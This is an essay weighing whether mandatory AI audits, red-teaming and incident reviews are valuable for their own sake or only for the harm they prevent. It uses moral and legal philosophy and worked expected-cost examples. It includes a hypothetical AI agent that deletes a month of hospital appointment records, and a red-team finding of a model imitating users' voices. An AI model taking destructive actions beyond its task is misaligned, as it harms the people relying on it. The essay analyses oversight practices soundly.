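# Are mandatory AI audits, red-teaming and incident reviews valuable in themselves or only for the safety they produce?

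## The three procedures and the ways a procedure can be valuable

An AI audit is a systematic check, by an independent party, of an AI developer's claims, practices or systems against a stated standard. Red-teaming means probing a system as an adversary would, to find flaws before others do. An incident review is an inquiry into what happened, why, and who is accountable after a failure or near miss. Some AI companies adopted these practices voluntarily, and governments have begun to require them. Illinois imposes such duties by statute. California requires the largest developers to report serious safety incidents to the state, and New York has enacted a similar law. The European Union's AI Act requires providers of the most capable general-purpose models to conduct adversarial testing and report incidents.

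People usually defend mandatory audits, red-teaming and incident reviews by saying that they prevent harm. Some also think that a company that exposes the public to a serious risk owes the public an independent examination of its work, even if the examination finds no problems. If they are right, the procedures have a value that counting accidents would not measure. Whether they have this value would matter less if everyone could see how much harm they prevent, but the worst disasters may be too rare for anyone to measure that.

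### What an audit involves

*Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) is a detailed proposal for auditing "frontier" AI, meaning general-purpose systems no more than a year behind the best available. An audit, as the paper defines it, includes both verification and evaluation, and depends on access to information that the company does not publish. Verification is confirming that a specific claim is true, such as a company's figure for the computing power it used in training. Evaluation is measuring or analysing the properties of a system or of the organisation that runs it.

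Under their plan, an audit runs roughly as follows. The auditor settles the scope, meaning which systems and risks to examine, and the standard, which may be the company's own safety policy, a regulation or industry best practice. The company then gives the auditor access to non-public material: model internals, training and governance records, and interviews with staff. The auditor tests the systems and checks the company's claims against this material, and can choose the measures rather than accept the company's preferred ones. The company can correct factual errors but can't bargain over the conclusions. The auditor then writes a report that states the scope, the conclusions, the reasoning behind them and how much confidence they deserve. The company's board receives the full text, regulators sometimes do, and the public may get a summary without the sensitive parts.

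Nobody runs audits quite like this yet. The closest example is the testing of models before release by two government bodies, the UK AI Security Institute and the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation. Brundage and colleagues report that the testers found safety problems and that the developers dealt with them before release. A full audit would also have checked the companies' practices, and their claims about those practices, against a standard.

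A favourable audit shows that an independent party, on a certain date and with a certain degree of access, found that a claim was true or that a company met a standard. Its value depends greatly on that access. Brundage and colleagues propose four "AI Assurance Levels". At the lower levels, the auditor relies heavily on what the company provides and can draw conclusions mainly about one particular system. At the top level, the auditor could rule out material deception by the company. Brundage and colleagues place the best current practice at level 1 and consider levels 3 and 4 not yet feasible, so an audit today cannot rule out skilful deception.

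Audits also go out of date. Developers keep changing their models and the software around them, so a conclusion that was accurate at the time of the audit can become misleading within days or weeks. Brundage and colleagues therefore want every finding to state the conditions under which it holds. A company can also comply fully with a safety policy that is too weak, so an accurate finding of compliance does not show that the policy is adequate.

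### What a red-team exercise involves

Red-teamers can start without a standard. They guess what could go wrong and try to make it happen. *OpenAI's Approach to External Red Teaming for AI Models and Systems* (Ahmad, Agarwal and colleagues, 2024) describes how OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT, runs such exercises with outside experts. Because the paper is the company's account of its own practice, it is better evidence of how the exercises are run than of how well they work.

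OpenAI first picks the testers, such as chemists for one model and misinformation researchers for another, based on what it does not yet know about the model and which threats worry it most. It then decides which version of the model they will see, which greatly affects what the results mean. Testers can learn what the system is capable of from a version without safeguards, but that is not the product people will use. If they test the released product instead, the public already has access to it. The company gives the testers an interface, instructions and a format for recording their findings. They record what they typed, what the model returned and how serious they think it is. OpenAI's staff then review the records and decide whether each output breaks an existing policy or whether the policy needs to change. They also turn some of the successful attacks into automated tests, which the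 company can rerun on later versions with little effort.

When red-teamers tested GPT-4o's speech features, they found that the model sometimes unintentionally answered in an imitation of the user's voice, which could enable fraud and impersonation. OpenAI used the findings to build safeguards, along with tests that detect when the model's voice drifts from the preset one.

A single recording of that kind proves that the flaw exists, but a clean result shows only that these testers found nothing in this version in the time they had. A list of flaws also doesn't show how often ordinary users would encounter them. Ahmad and colleagues add that findings become less relevant as a model changes, and that testers will need more expertise to judge the output of more capable systems. They also concede that red-teaming needs to be combined with thresholds set by outsiders and accountability for the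 risks it uncovers. Without those, a red team can report an alarming result and the developer can release the model anyway.

### What an incident review involves

An incident review starts from a failure or a near miss. Suppose a hospital asks an AI agent, a system that can act on a computer by itself, to tidy its appointment records, and the agent deletes a month of bookings. The reviewers first secure the logs before anyone overwrites them, then use them to reconstruct what instruction the agent received, what it did, and when a person noticed. Next they look for the causes. They might find that the agent had been given permission to delete records when it never needed it, that a tester at the developer had reported a similar deletion months before, and that a manager had judged the problem too unlikely to delay the release. The reviewers recommend changes that would prevent a repeat. They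 also establish who made each decision and ask those people to account for it.

A review like this can show how one failure happened in circumstances that no tester thought of, but not how common such failures are or what other kinds could occur. The reviewers also know the outcome, which makes the tester's warning look clearer than it may have looked to the manager at the time.

An incident review also differs from the other two procedures in whom it can protect. Auditors and red-teamers who work before release can protect the people whom the model would otherwise have harmed. A review comes after the harm, so any safety it produces benefits future patients. The patients who lost their appointments get at most an explanation and perhaps some redress.

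### Instrumental, intrinsic and constitutive value

A thing has instrumental value when it is valuable because of what it brings about. Raz (2024) defines this broadly enough to include what a thing is likely to bring about, or what people may use it for. An audit that uncovers nothing can therefore have instrumental value, provided there was a fair chance beforehand that it would uncover something, just as a smoke alarm is worth buying even if the house never catches fire.

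Something has intrinsic value if it is valuable for its own sake. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Intrinsic vs. Extrinsic Value* (2002) introduces the idea by asking why it is good to help people in need, and then why each answer is itself good. Helping is good because it meets people's needs, and meeting their needs is good perhaps because it pleases them. Eventually the person answering has to say "it just is", and whatever they say this about is what they take to be intrinsically good. The same questions can be asked about audits. An audit is good because it catches faults, and catching faults is good because fewer people get hurt. Most people would stop there, and on this account the audit is valuable only because it prevents injuries. Someone who thinks audits are intrinsically valuable could answer "it just is" when first asked why an audit is good.

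It sounds odd to say that a hearing is simply good, and few people would put it so baldly. But a hearing can also be valuable as part of a fair trial. It is some of what the trial's fairness consists in, rather than something that causes fairness later, as a vaccine causes immunity. This is constitutive value, the value a thing has as part of something valuable for its own sake. James (2022), writing about the value that natural things have for people, draws the same distinction between being part of a valuable whole and being a means to it. Constitutive value depends on the whole being there. A hearing in a show trial, where the judge has already decided the verdict, contributes nothing to fairness because the trial isn't fair. If audits have constitutive value, they can presumably lose it in the same way.

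### Korsgaard's two contrasts

The word "intrinsic" is ambiguous in a way that can confuse this discussion. In her classic paper *Two Distinctions in Goodness* (1983), Christine Korsgaard argued that philosophers had conflated two distinctions. One is between valuing a thing as an end, for its own sake, and valuing it as a means to something else. The other is between a thing that has its value in itself and a thing that gets its value from some other source. The familiar pair "intrinsic or instrumental" takes one term from each distinction, which makes it easy to assume that whatever is worth wanting for its own sake must have its value in itself.

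Her counterexample is a gorgeously enamelled frying pan. Somebody might reasonably treasure it for its own sake, but its value depends on the part it plays in people's lives. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy adds a similar example from Shelly Kagan. The pen Lincoln used to sign the Emancipation Proclamation may be worth having for its own sake, entirely because of what he did with it.

The question about audits is whether they deserve to be valued as ends or only for their effects. Nobody thinks that an audit has value in itself in the strict sense, regardless of its relations to anything else, because an audit is more or less a relation, in which someone examines a company on behalf of people whom the company puts at risk. The encyclopedia recommends keeping the traditional word "intrinsic" for what is valuable for its own sake, even if that value depends on a thing's relations. In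 that sense, an audit might have intrinsic value even though it would be pointless without a company to examine or people at risk.

Constitutive value does not fit comfortably into Korsgaard's scheme, and an example in Langton's *Objective and Unconditioned Value* (2007) helps to show why. Langton imagines a man, Rudolph, who values his wedding ring for the sake of his marriage, rather than for its own sake or for its useful effects. His attitude doesn't fit a simple division between ends and means, because he values the ring for its connection to something else. Someone who values an audit as part of treating the public properly is in much the same position, and can deny that audits are ends in themselves without conceding that they are mere tools.

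Langton also separates how people value things from whether the things have value. A miser loves money for its own sake, although money is only good for what it buys, and penicillin was useful for millennia before anyone knew it. So it proves little if regulators have grown fond of audits or engineers find them tiresome, because the question is whether those attitudes are warranted.

Korsgaard (1996) opens by distinguishing the goodness of things from the rightness or justice of actions, policies and institutions, and says that her distinctions concern goodness. A law that requires audits is a policy, so someone who says that a developer owes the public an audit may be making a claim about justice. That claim need not rest on audits being good things to have. Similarly, a debtor ought to repay even a creditor who is too rich to notice the money.

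### Rawls on three kinds of procedure

In *A Theory of Justice*, the political philosopher John Rawls (1999) distinguishes three ways a procedure can be related to a just result. They differ in whether there is a standard for the right result independent of the procedure, and whether any procedure is sure to reach it.

In perfect procedural justice, there is an independent standard for a fair result and a procedure that guarantees that result. Suppose several people want to divide a cake, and the fair division is an equal one. If the person who cuts the cake must take the last piece, they will cut equal slices to get as large a piece as possible. Rawls thinks perfect procedures are rare, if not impossible, in cases of much practical interest.

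Imperfect procedural justice has an independent standard for the right result but no procedure that is certain to reach it. Rawls's example is a criminal trial. The right result is to convict the defendant if and only if he committed the offence, and whether he did does not depend on the court. But a court can follow the law scrupulously and still convict an innocent man, and Rawls says that such an injustice may be nobody's fault.

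Pure procedural justice has no separate standard for judging whether the outcome is fair. For example, some people might make a series of fair bets, which they join voluntarily, without cheating, and with an expected gain of zero on each bet. However the money ends up, the distribution is fair, or at least not unfair, because it came out of those bets. Rawls concludes that the players must actually make the bets. Almost any distribution could have come out of fair gambling, so that possibility alone doesn't justify a distribution.

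Audits and red-team exercises look like the trial. Whether a model will cause a catastrophe does not depend on whether anyone has examined it, and no examination is sure to detect the danger. An auditor can do everything properly and still clear a dangerous system. The same is true of an incident review to the extent that it investigates causes.

Deciding how much risk is acceptable may be different. In practice "safe" means "safe enough", and people who agree on every fact about a model can still disagree about what counts as enough. If no independent standard settles that, a fair way of deciding it begins to resemble the bet, where nothing can substitute for actually going through the procedure. Whether such a standard exists is contested.

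Rawls classifies procedures by how they relate to their results, which leaves open whether an imperfect procedure has value beyond its accuracy. He remarks that the rules of a trial should serve the search for truth "consistent with the other ends of the law", but he does not say there what those other ends are.

### The removal test

To clarify the disagreement, we can imagine that something else supplied everything an audit was supposed to bring about, while the rest of the world stayed the same, and then ask whether removing the audit would be a loss. This reverses the philosopher G. E. Moore's method for finding intrinsic goods, which was to imagine a thing existing entirely by itself and ask whether its existence would still be good. Moore's method works reasonably well for pleasure or beauty but not for audits, because an audit existing by itself would have no company to examine and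 nobody to protect.

Suppose someone has built an instrument that tests whether an AI model is safe, and everybody knows that it never errs. It certifies a new model as safe. In Rawls's terms, a perfect procedure has replaced an imperfect one. But no auditor has opened a file, no red team has tried an attack, and the company has explained itself to nobody. Is anything of value missing?

Audits do more than deliver a verdict. Brundage and colleagues expect that companies will invest in safeguards earlier if they know an outsider will audit them, that auditors will carry good practice from one company to another, and that the record of an audit will help a business show later that it took reasonable care. These benefits are all instrumental, so the instrument in the test must supply them too. Otherwise, someone who regrets losing the audit may only regret losing one of them. For an incident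 review, the instrument must instead give the true causes and a repair that is certain to prevent a repeat, without any inquiry, because a certificate of safety is no use after the failure.

Someone who holds the instrumental view, that these procedures are valuable only for the harm they prevent, would answer that nothing is missing, because the instrument does the same work better and presumably at lower cost. On this view, continuing the audits would serve no purpose.

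Someone who holds the procedural view would answer that something is missing. The people at risk now have a true certificate, but the company has not had to explain or justify its conduct to them or to anyone who acts for them. This obligation is usually called answerability. On this view, being audited is part of being answerable, so audits have constitutive value. In the hospital case, the patients would know why their appointments vanished, but the manager who approved the release would not have faced any questions from them. Someone who thought audits valuable for their own sake would also say that something was missing, so the test cannot distinguish the two positions.

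A sceptic about audits could accept either answer, because the sceptical view is mainly about how audits work in practice, where the instrument doesn't exist. The sceptic worries about the opposite case, in which the company has been audited and certified but the model is no safer than before. The audit then creates false assurance, meaning that it raises people's confidence in the model without making the model safer or showing it to be safe. A sceptic would say that removing such an audit could leave people better off, because they would stop relying on it.

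## The instrumental view that audits are worth the harm they prevent

Cars, medicines and nuclear technology must pass official checks in the United States before they reach the public. In *Check Before Launch*, a memo for the think tank Third Way, Sexton (2026) argues that the most powerful AI models should too, because in the wrong hands they could enable sophisticated cyberattacks or other catastrophes. Apollo Research's *Theories of Change for AI Auditing* (2023), an early statement by an organisation that tests AI systems for dangerous behaviour, gives a similar reason: "The primary goal of auditing is to identify and therefore reduce risks from AI."

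On the instrumental view, an audit, a red-team exercise or an incident review is worth the harm it can be expected to prevent, less what it costs. Almost everyone who favours audits accepts some argument of this kind, but people who hold the instrumental view think no other kind counts.

A report doesn't prevent harm by itself, so people who hold this view need to explain how audits, red-teaming and incident reviews lead to safety. These procedures can improve safety in four main ways. Reviewers may find a flaw that the developer then fixes. Developers who expect a review may take more care. Lawmakers may learn from the findings what to require next. The findings may also reach others who can act on them, such as customers and insurers.

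### Finding flaws

Outsiders can find flaws that a developer has missed or would rather not see. Brundage and colleagues say a company's own tests tend to fall short because its staff may lack the expertise to foresee every risk and may talk each other out of their doubts. The company also wants to release the model, so managers may press the safety team to test less or approve the model early. An outside auditor brings different expertise and has no release date to meet.

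Searching for flaws can be worthwhile even if it often fails. Apollo Research points out that finding some of the flaws already reduces the risk. The value of the search depends on what the developer would have done without it. *A guide to value of information methods for prioritising research* defines the value of new information as the expected loss without it minus the expected loss with it. Expected loss is the sum of each possible loss multiplied by its probability.

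In an example with invented figures, a developer is about to release a model that has a 0.5% chance of containing a dangerous flaw. If the model is flawed, releasing it causes a loss of $1 billion. A mitigation that removes the danger completely costs $10 million. Without a test, the expected loss from releasing the model as it is comes to $5 million (0.5% of $1 billion), so the developer does better to take the risk than to pay for the mitigation.

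Now a red team tests the model first. It catches 60% of dangerous flaws but also raises a false alarm on 10% of sound models. The developer mitigates whenever there is an alarm and otherwise releases the model as it is.

| The model | Red team's result | Probability | Cost if this happens | Expected cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flawed | Alarm | 0.3% | 10 | 0.030 |
| Flawed | Nothing found | 0.2% | 1,000 | 2.000 |
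| Sound | Alarm | 9.95% | 10 | 0.995 |
| Sound | Nothing found | 89.55% | 0 | 0 |
| Total | | 100% | | 3.025 |

Testing lowers the expected cost from 5 to 3.025, so it is worth running if the red team charges less than the difference of 1.975. Most of the remaining cost comes from flaws that the red team misses. The infallible instrument in the removal test would be worth 4.95, because the developer would pay for mitigation only when the model was flawed. This red team provides about 40% of that value, even though it misses two flaws in five.

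The test loses its value once the red team raises false alarms on about 30% of sound models, because an alarm is then such weak evidence that the developer might as well ignore it. The test also has no value if mitigation costs very little. If it cost 2 instead of 10, for example, the test would change nothing, because the developer should mitigate every model, including those that pass.

All this assumes that testers can look for the flaw. *Auditing AI Behavior* (Diakopoulos, 2026) cites earlier research that found some of AI's effects on society unsuitable for auditing, and adds that some problems become visible only over a long time. A red team that catches 60% of the flaws it looks for could still miss all of these.

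### Acting on the findings

In the example, the developer acted on every alarm. Suppose it instead acts on only one in seven, chosen at random. The test is then worth a seventh as much, about 0.28. If the red team charges 1, the developer would do better not to hire it, even though the testers are as good as before.

Dismissing an alarm is a mistake in the example, even though about 97% of alarms are false. A model that has set one off still has a 2.9% chance of being flawed, so dismissing the alarm carries an expected loss of about 29, while mitigation costs 10. Developers might ignore alarms anyway, because a manager who dismisses one will nearly always turn out to be right.

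Zhang and Esposito (2026), in *Reliability of AI Agents*, model a company that has deployed an AI agent and cannot directly observe how reliable it is. They prove that if the company cannot make repairs, or has fixed its repair schedule in advance, evaluation is a pure cost because it leaves expected losses unchanged. They conclude that evaluation and repair budgets must be judged together.

People who work on audits and red-teaming say much the same in less formal terms. Miranda Bogen directs the AI Governance Lab at the Center for Democracy & Technology and once led responsible-AI strategy at Meta. In September she said that outside testers "can't change companies' behavior without a complementary suite of tools", citing the limits of third-party checks in finance and aviation (Broadband Breakfast, *CDT's Miranda Bogen Presses for AI Audits That Can Change Company Behavior*, 2026). In *Red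 Teaming AI Red Teaming* (2025), Majumdar, Pendleton and Gupta want developers to track each problem the red team finds, rank it by risk, fix it and check that the fix has not caused a new one. Without those steps, they write, red-teaming becomes "merely a performative exercise".

Apollo Research applies this view to its own work as an auditor. It says there is "not much point in doing audits" if auditors' recommendations do not lead to safer systems. In 2023 auditors could only make recommendations, and Apollo wanted regulators to be able to stop a release based on auditors' findings. Whether companies act on those findings is an empirical question, and the answer could greatly affect how much an audit is worth.

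Findings also have to reach the developer while they are still true. Zhang and Esposito studied an AI agent that conducts job interviews, which reviewers scored in 14 batches over five months. They estimate that after about five weeks, uncertainty about the agent's reliability was as large as the biggest change they saw from any update. The estimate is imprecise and comes from one agent at one company. If it held more widely, an annual audit would leave a company uninformed for most of the year.

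Their model also gives a rule for how often to evaluate. When sampling error is small, the best interval is roughly √(2c/(κq)), where c is the cost of an evaluation, κ is how costly it is to be uncertain about the agent, and q is how fast the agent drifts. The company should evaluate half as often if evaluations become four times as expensive, and twice as often if the agent drifts four times as fast. A regulator who held the instrumental view would want to set audit frequency this way, and would have no reason to copy the yearly schedule of financial audits.

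### Deterring carelessness

The prospect of a review can prevent harm before the review takes place. Suppose a firm saves 2 by skipping a precaution and pays a penalty of 20 if an auditor catches it. With a 5% chance of detection, the expected penalty is 1 and skipping is profitable, but with a 15% chance, the expected penalty rises to 3 and skipping loses money. A firm that cares only about money complies once the chance of detection exceeds 10%, which is the saving divided by the penalty. *Strategic Classification Has a Missing Lever* (2026) states the general condition that the probability of detection multiplied by the penalty must at least equal the gain from cheating.

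That standard can be fairly easy for auditors to meet. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) gives an example involving companies that handle personal data. An auditor inspects 8 of a company's 20 controls and notices a deficiency in an inspected control 80% of the time, so the chance of catching any particular deficiency is 0.8 × 8/20, or 32%. That is a poor rate for finding every deficiency, but it is more than three times what would deter the firm above. By the same formula, inspecting three controls would give a 12% chance, which is just enough. The firm must not know in advance which three will be inspected, or it will fix those and neglect the rest.

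Over three yearly audits, the chance of catching the deficiency rises to 68.6%, assuming the audits are independent. But an auditor who misses a problem because she doesn't understand the technology will probably miss it again the next year.

An audit that finds nothing may still have worked, since the firm may have complied because it expected to be audited. But an incompetent auditor can also find nothing, and the two reports could look the same. Telling them apart would require knowing what the firm would have done if it had expected no audit.

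A firm's beliefs about how often it will be audited matter as much as how good the auditor is. In *Strategic Classification Has a Missing Lever*, the simple condition holds when the inspector has committed to a known rate of auditing. If inspections are hidden or the commitment is doubtful, firms respond to the rate they expect, which may be lower than the real one. A regulator that wants to deter firms should therefore announce that it will audit them, even if it keeps the details of the tests secret.

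False accusations weaken deterrence too. If auditors wrongly penalise 5% of compliant firms, a firm that takes the precaution pays 2 for it and still expects to lose 1 in penalties. The chance of catching a firm that skips the precaution must then exceed 15% for compliance to cost less than violation.

On the instrumental view, making a firm comply with a rule is only useful if the precaution the rule requires is useful. Suppose that skipping the precaution would raise the chance of a dangerous flaw from 0.5% to 1%. In the red-team example, that adds 5 to the expected loss from releasing an untested model and saves the firm only 2, so deterring the firm is worth 3. If the rule instead required a form that nobody reads, the same penalty would make the firm complete the form but wouldn't improve safety.

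Incident reviews also offer some protection before any incident happens, because they act as a deterrent. In the hospital case, a manager dismissed a tester's warning that the agent might delete records. A manager who expected to explain that decision to investigators after an accident might have taken the warning more seriously.

### Producing knowledge for later rules

Governments have to make rules for AI before they know much about which rules work. *Trust but Verify*, a Carnegie Endowment for International Peace report by Singer, Bateman and colleagues (2026), calls this an "evidence dilemma". Lawmakers who act too early may entrench ineffective policies, and those who wait may leave people exposed to serious risks. According to the report, California's law is meant to ease the dilemma by generating evidence. Companies design their own ways of managing risk and disclose the evidence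 for them, and public bodies can check those disclosures. Legislators can then use what they learn to write better rules.

A finding can be useful in this way even if the company that receives it does nothing. The theorem about evaluation without repair concerns one company and its own losses. If a red team finds a dangerous flaw in a model and the developer doesn't fix it, the test has done nothing for that developer's users. But the legislature may read about the flaw and require every developer to guard against it, and some of the test's value then comes from decisions at companies the red team never tested. A review that comes too late for the people an incident harmed can be useful in the same way.

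Developers also learn from one another's results. Apollo Research argues that good evaluations would give developers many attempts at making advanced AI safe instead of one. A developer could see its safety method fail in testing, change the method and try again, whereas without evaluations it might discover the failure only when the deployed system caused a catastrophe. This depends on the evaluations being good enough to expose the failure, which was far from assured when Apollo wrote.

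Lawmakers can learn little from audit reports unless the results are comparable. Two of the reviewers who scored the interviewing agent for Zhang and Esposito differed by 0.79 standard deviations on the same batches. When the stricter reviewer joined, the raw scores stopped rising, although the agent was improving. After adjustment for who did the scoring, its reliability had risen by 0.53 standard deviations between March and August 2026. A regulator who compared raw audit results from several firms could similarly mistake the developer with the strictest auditor for the one with the most dangerous model.

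The benefit of this route is probably the hardest of the four to quantify. It depends on whether legislators read the evidence, understand it and pass legislation, perhaps years later. A cautious advocate of the instrumental view would give it some weight but would hesitate to defend an expensive audit on this ground alone.

### Informing people who can act

Many people outside the company and the legislature also make decisions that affect how safe AI is. Customers choose which model to buy, investors choose which developer to fund, and campaigners choose which practices to contest. Diakopoulos writes, "Audits don't ensure accountability; they produce information for others to act on." He is concerned with accountability as well as preventing harm, but his remark fits the instrumental view, which values information by what people do with it.

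Markets can reward the wrong developers if nobody has this information. Brundage and colleagues explain that a responsible developer spends more on safety, while a less careful rival can make the same claims for less money. Customers who can't tell the two apart have no reason to pay extra for the safer model, so the responsible company loses business. An independent audit lets customers see the difference. Government departments and hospitals could also rely on one shared assessment, since few of them have the expertise to evaluate each model themselves.

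Insurers could apply similar pressure. They have no trusted third-party basis for judging catastrophic risks, according to an article in Fortune (2026) about the FRONTIER Act, a bipartisan bill in the US Congress that would place outside evaluators inside AI companies. Brundage and colleagues report that some insurers exclude harms from AI altogether. If audits showed which developers were careful, insurers could charge the careless ones more. Developers would then have a financial reason to improve their safeguards, even without an order from a regulator.

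This works only if the information is good and the developer can't easily explain it away. Diakopoulos notes that the target of an audit has less room to dispute what the findings mean if it can't attack the methods. The auditor's independence and access therefore help determine whether an insurer, a journalist or a court believes the report.

### False assurance as a cost

People who act on good information will also act on misleading information. In the red-team example, suppose the developer takes a pass as proof of safety and drops another safeguard that would have limited the damage. A flaw that the red team missed now causes a loss of 2,000 instead of 1,000, so the expected loss from missed flaws rises from 2 to 4. Adding the 1.025 that the developer spends on mitigation after alarms gives 5.025, slightly more than the expected loss of 5 from releasing the model untested. The test now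 does net harm, although the red team catches as many flaws as before.

A pass does justify some extra confidence, because it lowers the chance that the model is flawed from 0.5% to about 0.22%. If keeping the safeguard cost more than about 2.2, dropping it after a pass could be sensible, because that would save more than it added to the expected loss. (The figure of 5.025 leaves out any such saving.) The danger is that the developer keeps the saving while other people bear the loss, or that everyone treats 0.22% as zero.

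Apollo Research conceded that audits could do more harm than good. Auditors may misjudge how much their tests can show, and developers may use audits to hide poor safety practices. A company might also do less safety work of its own because it expects the auditors to catch any problems, or cite the audit to avoid liability after an accident. Apollo still expected audits to be strongly beneficial, provided that auditors communicate carefully and their methods improve. Because Apollo was describing its own line of work, its optimism deserves less weight than its concessions.

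Vague requirements make false assurance more likely. Bogen (2025), in *Making Sense of the AI Auditing Ecosystem*, argues that loose terminology allows "checkbox compliance", which looks rigorous but ignores real risks. If a law requires only "an assessment", a developer can choose a narrow test that it knows it will pass, and the public may hear only that someone assessed the model.

None of this shows that the instrumental view is wrong about what makes audits valuable. Its adherents can count false assurance as a drawback, along with the auditor's fee and false alarms, and oppose any audit whose drawbacks outweigh its benefits. A sceptic who thinks audits are mostly a comforting ritual may disagree with them only about how large the drawbacks usually are.

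### Whether an unproven audit should go

The instrumental view can seem to give companies an easy argument against being audited. Nobody has proved that any particular audit prevents catastrophes. If an audit is valuable only for the harm it prevents, perhaps a government should abolish it until someone proves that it does.

A lack of proof that audits prevent harm doesn't show that they prevent none. On the instrumental view, the value of an audit depends on its expected benefit, which can be large even when the evidence is poor. Vickers, Van Claster and colleagues (2023), in *Decision curve analysis*, make this point about statistical models that help doctors decide which patients need a biopsy. They imagine a statistician who has to catch a train and can take either of two buses. On past data, one bus gets her there on time 70% of the time and the other 67%. The difference is far from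 statistically significant, but she should still take the first bus, because she has to take one of them and the evidence slightly favours that one.

A government is in a similar position when a developer is ready to release a model. If it waits for better evidence on audits, nobody checks the model in the meantime. Vickers and colleagues note that people have used calls for "further research" to avoid curbs on tobacco and pollution. They think uncertainty is a reason to collect more data, but that the decision-maker should choose the better option now and collect the data while using it. For audits, that would mean running the ones that look worthwhile and keeping records good enough to show later whether they were.

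The statistician loses nothing by choosing the slightly better bus, but an audit takes money and time. Its expected benefit has to outweigh both, so a government needs at least a rough estimate of each. When estimates are rough, Vickers and colleagues suggest working out how wrong a figure would have to be before the decision changed. In the red-team example, the shakiest figure is surely the 0.5% chance of a dangerous flaw. If the red team charges 1, the test is worth running as long as the true chance is between about 0.34% and just under 2%. Below that range, flaws are too rare to justify the fee and the false alarms. Above it, the developer should mitigate every model without waiting for a test. A legislator therefore needs only reason to think that the chance lies in that range.

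By the same reasoning, defenders of an audit can't just say that its benefits are unproven but possible. They have to explain how it would reduce harm and give some reason to expect it to work that way. If they can't, or if the expected benefit is smaller than the cost, people who hold the instrumental view would drop the audit, even if those exposed to the risk still wanted someone to examine the system.

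## The procedural view that independent scrutiny is owed to people put at risk

On the procedural view, people who want an independent examination of a risk they live with can be entitled to one, even if it will probably prevent nothing. A company that exposes them to a grave risk owes them that examination, roughly as a court owes a defendant a hearing. Legal theorists developed this idea decades ago for courts and government agencies, and much of the dispute about audits is over how far it applies to companies.

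### Process values

In *Ocenianie i usprawnianie procedur prawnych*, the Polish translation of a 1974 article, Summers (2021) imagines that a criminal gang takes control of the legislature in a small democracy called Bodea. The gang would probably pass bad laws, but even if it happened to pass good ones, Summers thinks the lawmaking would still be bad as a process because it would have displaced democratic government. In his other example, the police lose faith in the courts and begin to "convict" and punish suspects themselves, breaking into homes and even torturing people. He argues that this process would be biased, inhumane and degrading however good the police became at punishing the right people.

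Summers calls the standards behind these judgments "process values". They make a legal process good as a process, apart from its tendency to produce good results. His examples include citizens' participation in government, procedural rationality, humaneness, and respect for dignity and privacy. In *Combinations of Decision-making Functions, Ex Parte Communications, and Related Biasing Influences*, Allison (1993) similarly distinguishes instrumental from noninstrumental values.

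Summers avoided the term "intrinsic value" because some philosophers take it to imply that a feature valued this way can't also be valued for its results, and he wanted to allow for both. An impartial judge, for example, makes fewer mistakes and also treats the defendant decently. If Summers is right, evidence that audits prevent harm doesn't show that this is their only value.

He also thought process values matter especially where people disagree about what a good result would be, or can't check whether they have achieved one. Both conditions seem to hold for catastrophic risks from AI. But a process can be good without anybody being entitled to it. To argue that the public is *owed* an audit, one needs an account of what people can demand from those who have power over them.

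### Dignity and participation

Jerry Mashaw, a law professor at Yale, offered such an account in a 1985 book on due process, the American constitutional guarantee of fair procedure. Cass (1986), reviewing the book in *Due Process in the Administrative State*, explains that Mashaw asked what could justify officials exercising discretion over other people's lives. One answer, which the US Supreme Court had adopted, is that a good procedure minimises the harm from errors. This is close to the instrumental view of audits. Mashaw objected that applying the Court's answer takes an enormous amount of information, and that accuracy is a stand-in for something else we care about.

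He thought that something else was dignity. People need legal arrangements that let them act as moral agents and respect themselves. They can't plan their lives if officials ignore the facts, so the dignitary theory can explain why accuracy matters as well as why people want reasons for decisions. Its main requirement is that the state not use its power to subject one person to another's will.

The theory is hard to use for choosing between procedures. Cass reports that Mashaw admits claims to respect have to be weighed against one another, with no obvious scale for doing so. A hearing doesn't necessarily show people more respect than a majority vote does. This is a problem for anyone who demands audits on grounds of dignity, because an elected legislature that decides not to require them may not have treated the public disrespectfully.

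Solum (2004), in *Procedural Justice*, also doubts that dignity alone can support the right to a hearing. When your colleagues shut you out of a meeting, they insult you only if you had a right to attend. So the insult depends on the right and can't be what creates it.

Solum bases the right on legitimacy. He asks how someone who loses a lawsuit can regard herself as bound by a judgment that she believes, or even knows, to be wrong. He answers that the court must have given her the right to observe the proceedings, present evidence and arguments, and learn the reasons for the decision. She need not use the right, but if she had it and kept quiet, she can't complain that the court ignored her case. Accuracy can't be her reason for accepting the judgment, since she has good reason to think it is wrong. Nor is it enough that she feels satisfied with the process, because people can feel satisfied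 with an unjust procedure.

Solum tests this with an imaginary tribunal named after the Star Chamber, an English court notorious for its secrecy. The tribunal convicts only the guilty, but it excludes the defendant completely. Solum judges it unfair even though a convicted defendant knows that she is guilty. He thinks it would still be unfair, and in some ways more horrifying, if she could watch but not speak. It would be slightly better if she could submit a statement but did not know what the court was considering. He concedes that some readers may not share these intuitions.

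The Star Chamber example applies the removal test to a courtroom. An infallible tribunal replaces a fallible trial, and Solum thinks the change loses something important, which is the participation of the person whom the judgment binds. This doesn't settle whether the absence of an audit wrongs the public in the same way.

### From hearings to explanations

Suppose a bank's AI system refuses a woman a loan. She might object that the system makes too many mistakes, that nobody has shown that its reasons are ones a bank may legitimately use, or that the bank has treated her as a thing to be sorted. Kaminski (2019), in *Binary Governance*, calls these kinds of concern instrumental, justificatory and dignitary, and argues that only individual rights can fully address the last two.

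On this account, audits are poorly suited to the dignitary and justificatory concerns. *Binary Governance* lists them, along with technical requirements and oversight boards, among the tools for addressing the instrumental concern with error and bias. An audit might show that the bank's system is accurate and unbiased overall, but the woman would still not know why it turned her down.

Kaminski writes that individual rights and accountability to the public and stakeholders are "not just goods in and of themselves" but also crucial to effective governance. An audit whose findings reached the public could be part of that accountability and might then share its value.

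The debate about explainable AI covers many of the same issues. Nobody can fully explain why the most advanced systems produce one output and not another, so people disagree about whether to use them for serious decisions. Buijsman (2026), in *Accuracy is not all you need! The Reasons to Require AI Explainability*, describes a group of philosophers who think a system only needs to be accurate enough. One of them, London, argues that doctors who insist on an explainable but less accurate system will leave some patients' diseases undiagnosed. Other philosophers hold that people need explanations to speak up for themselves, or that decisions about them are legitimate only if explained.

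Colaner (2022), in *Is explainable artificial intelligence intrinsically valuable?*, asks nearly the same question about explanations that people ask about audits. He accepts that explanations are useful for fairness, trust and accountability, but argues that they are also intrinsically valuable because unexplainable systems can dehumanise people. He gives separate arguments from participation, knowledge and what he calls actualization, and thinks any one of them would be enough.

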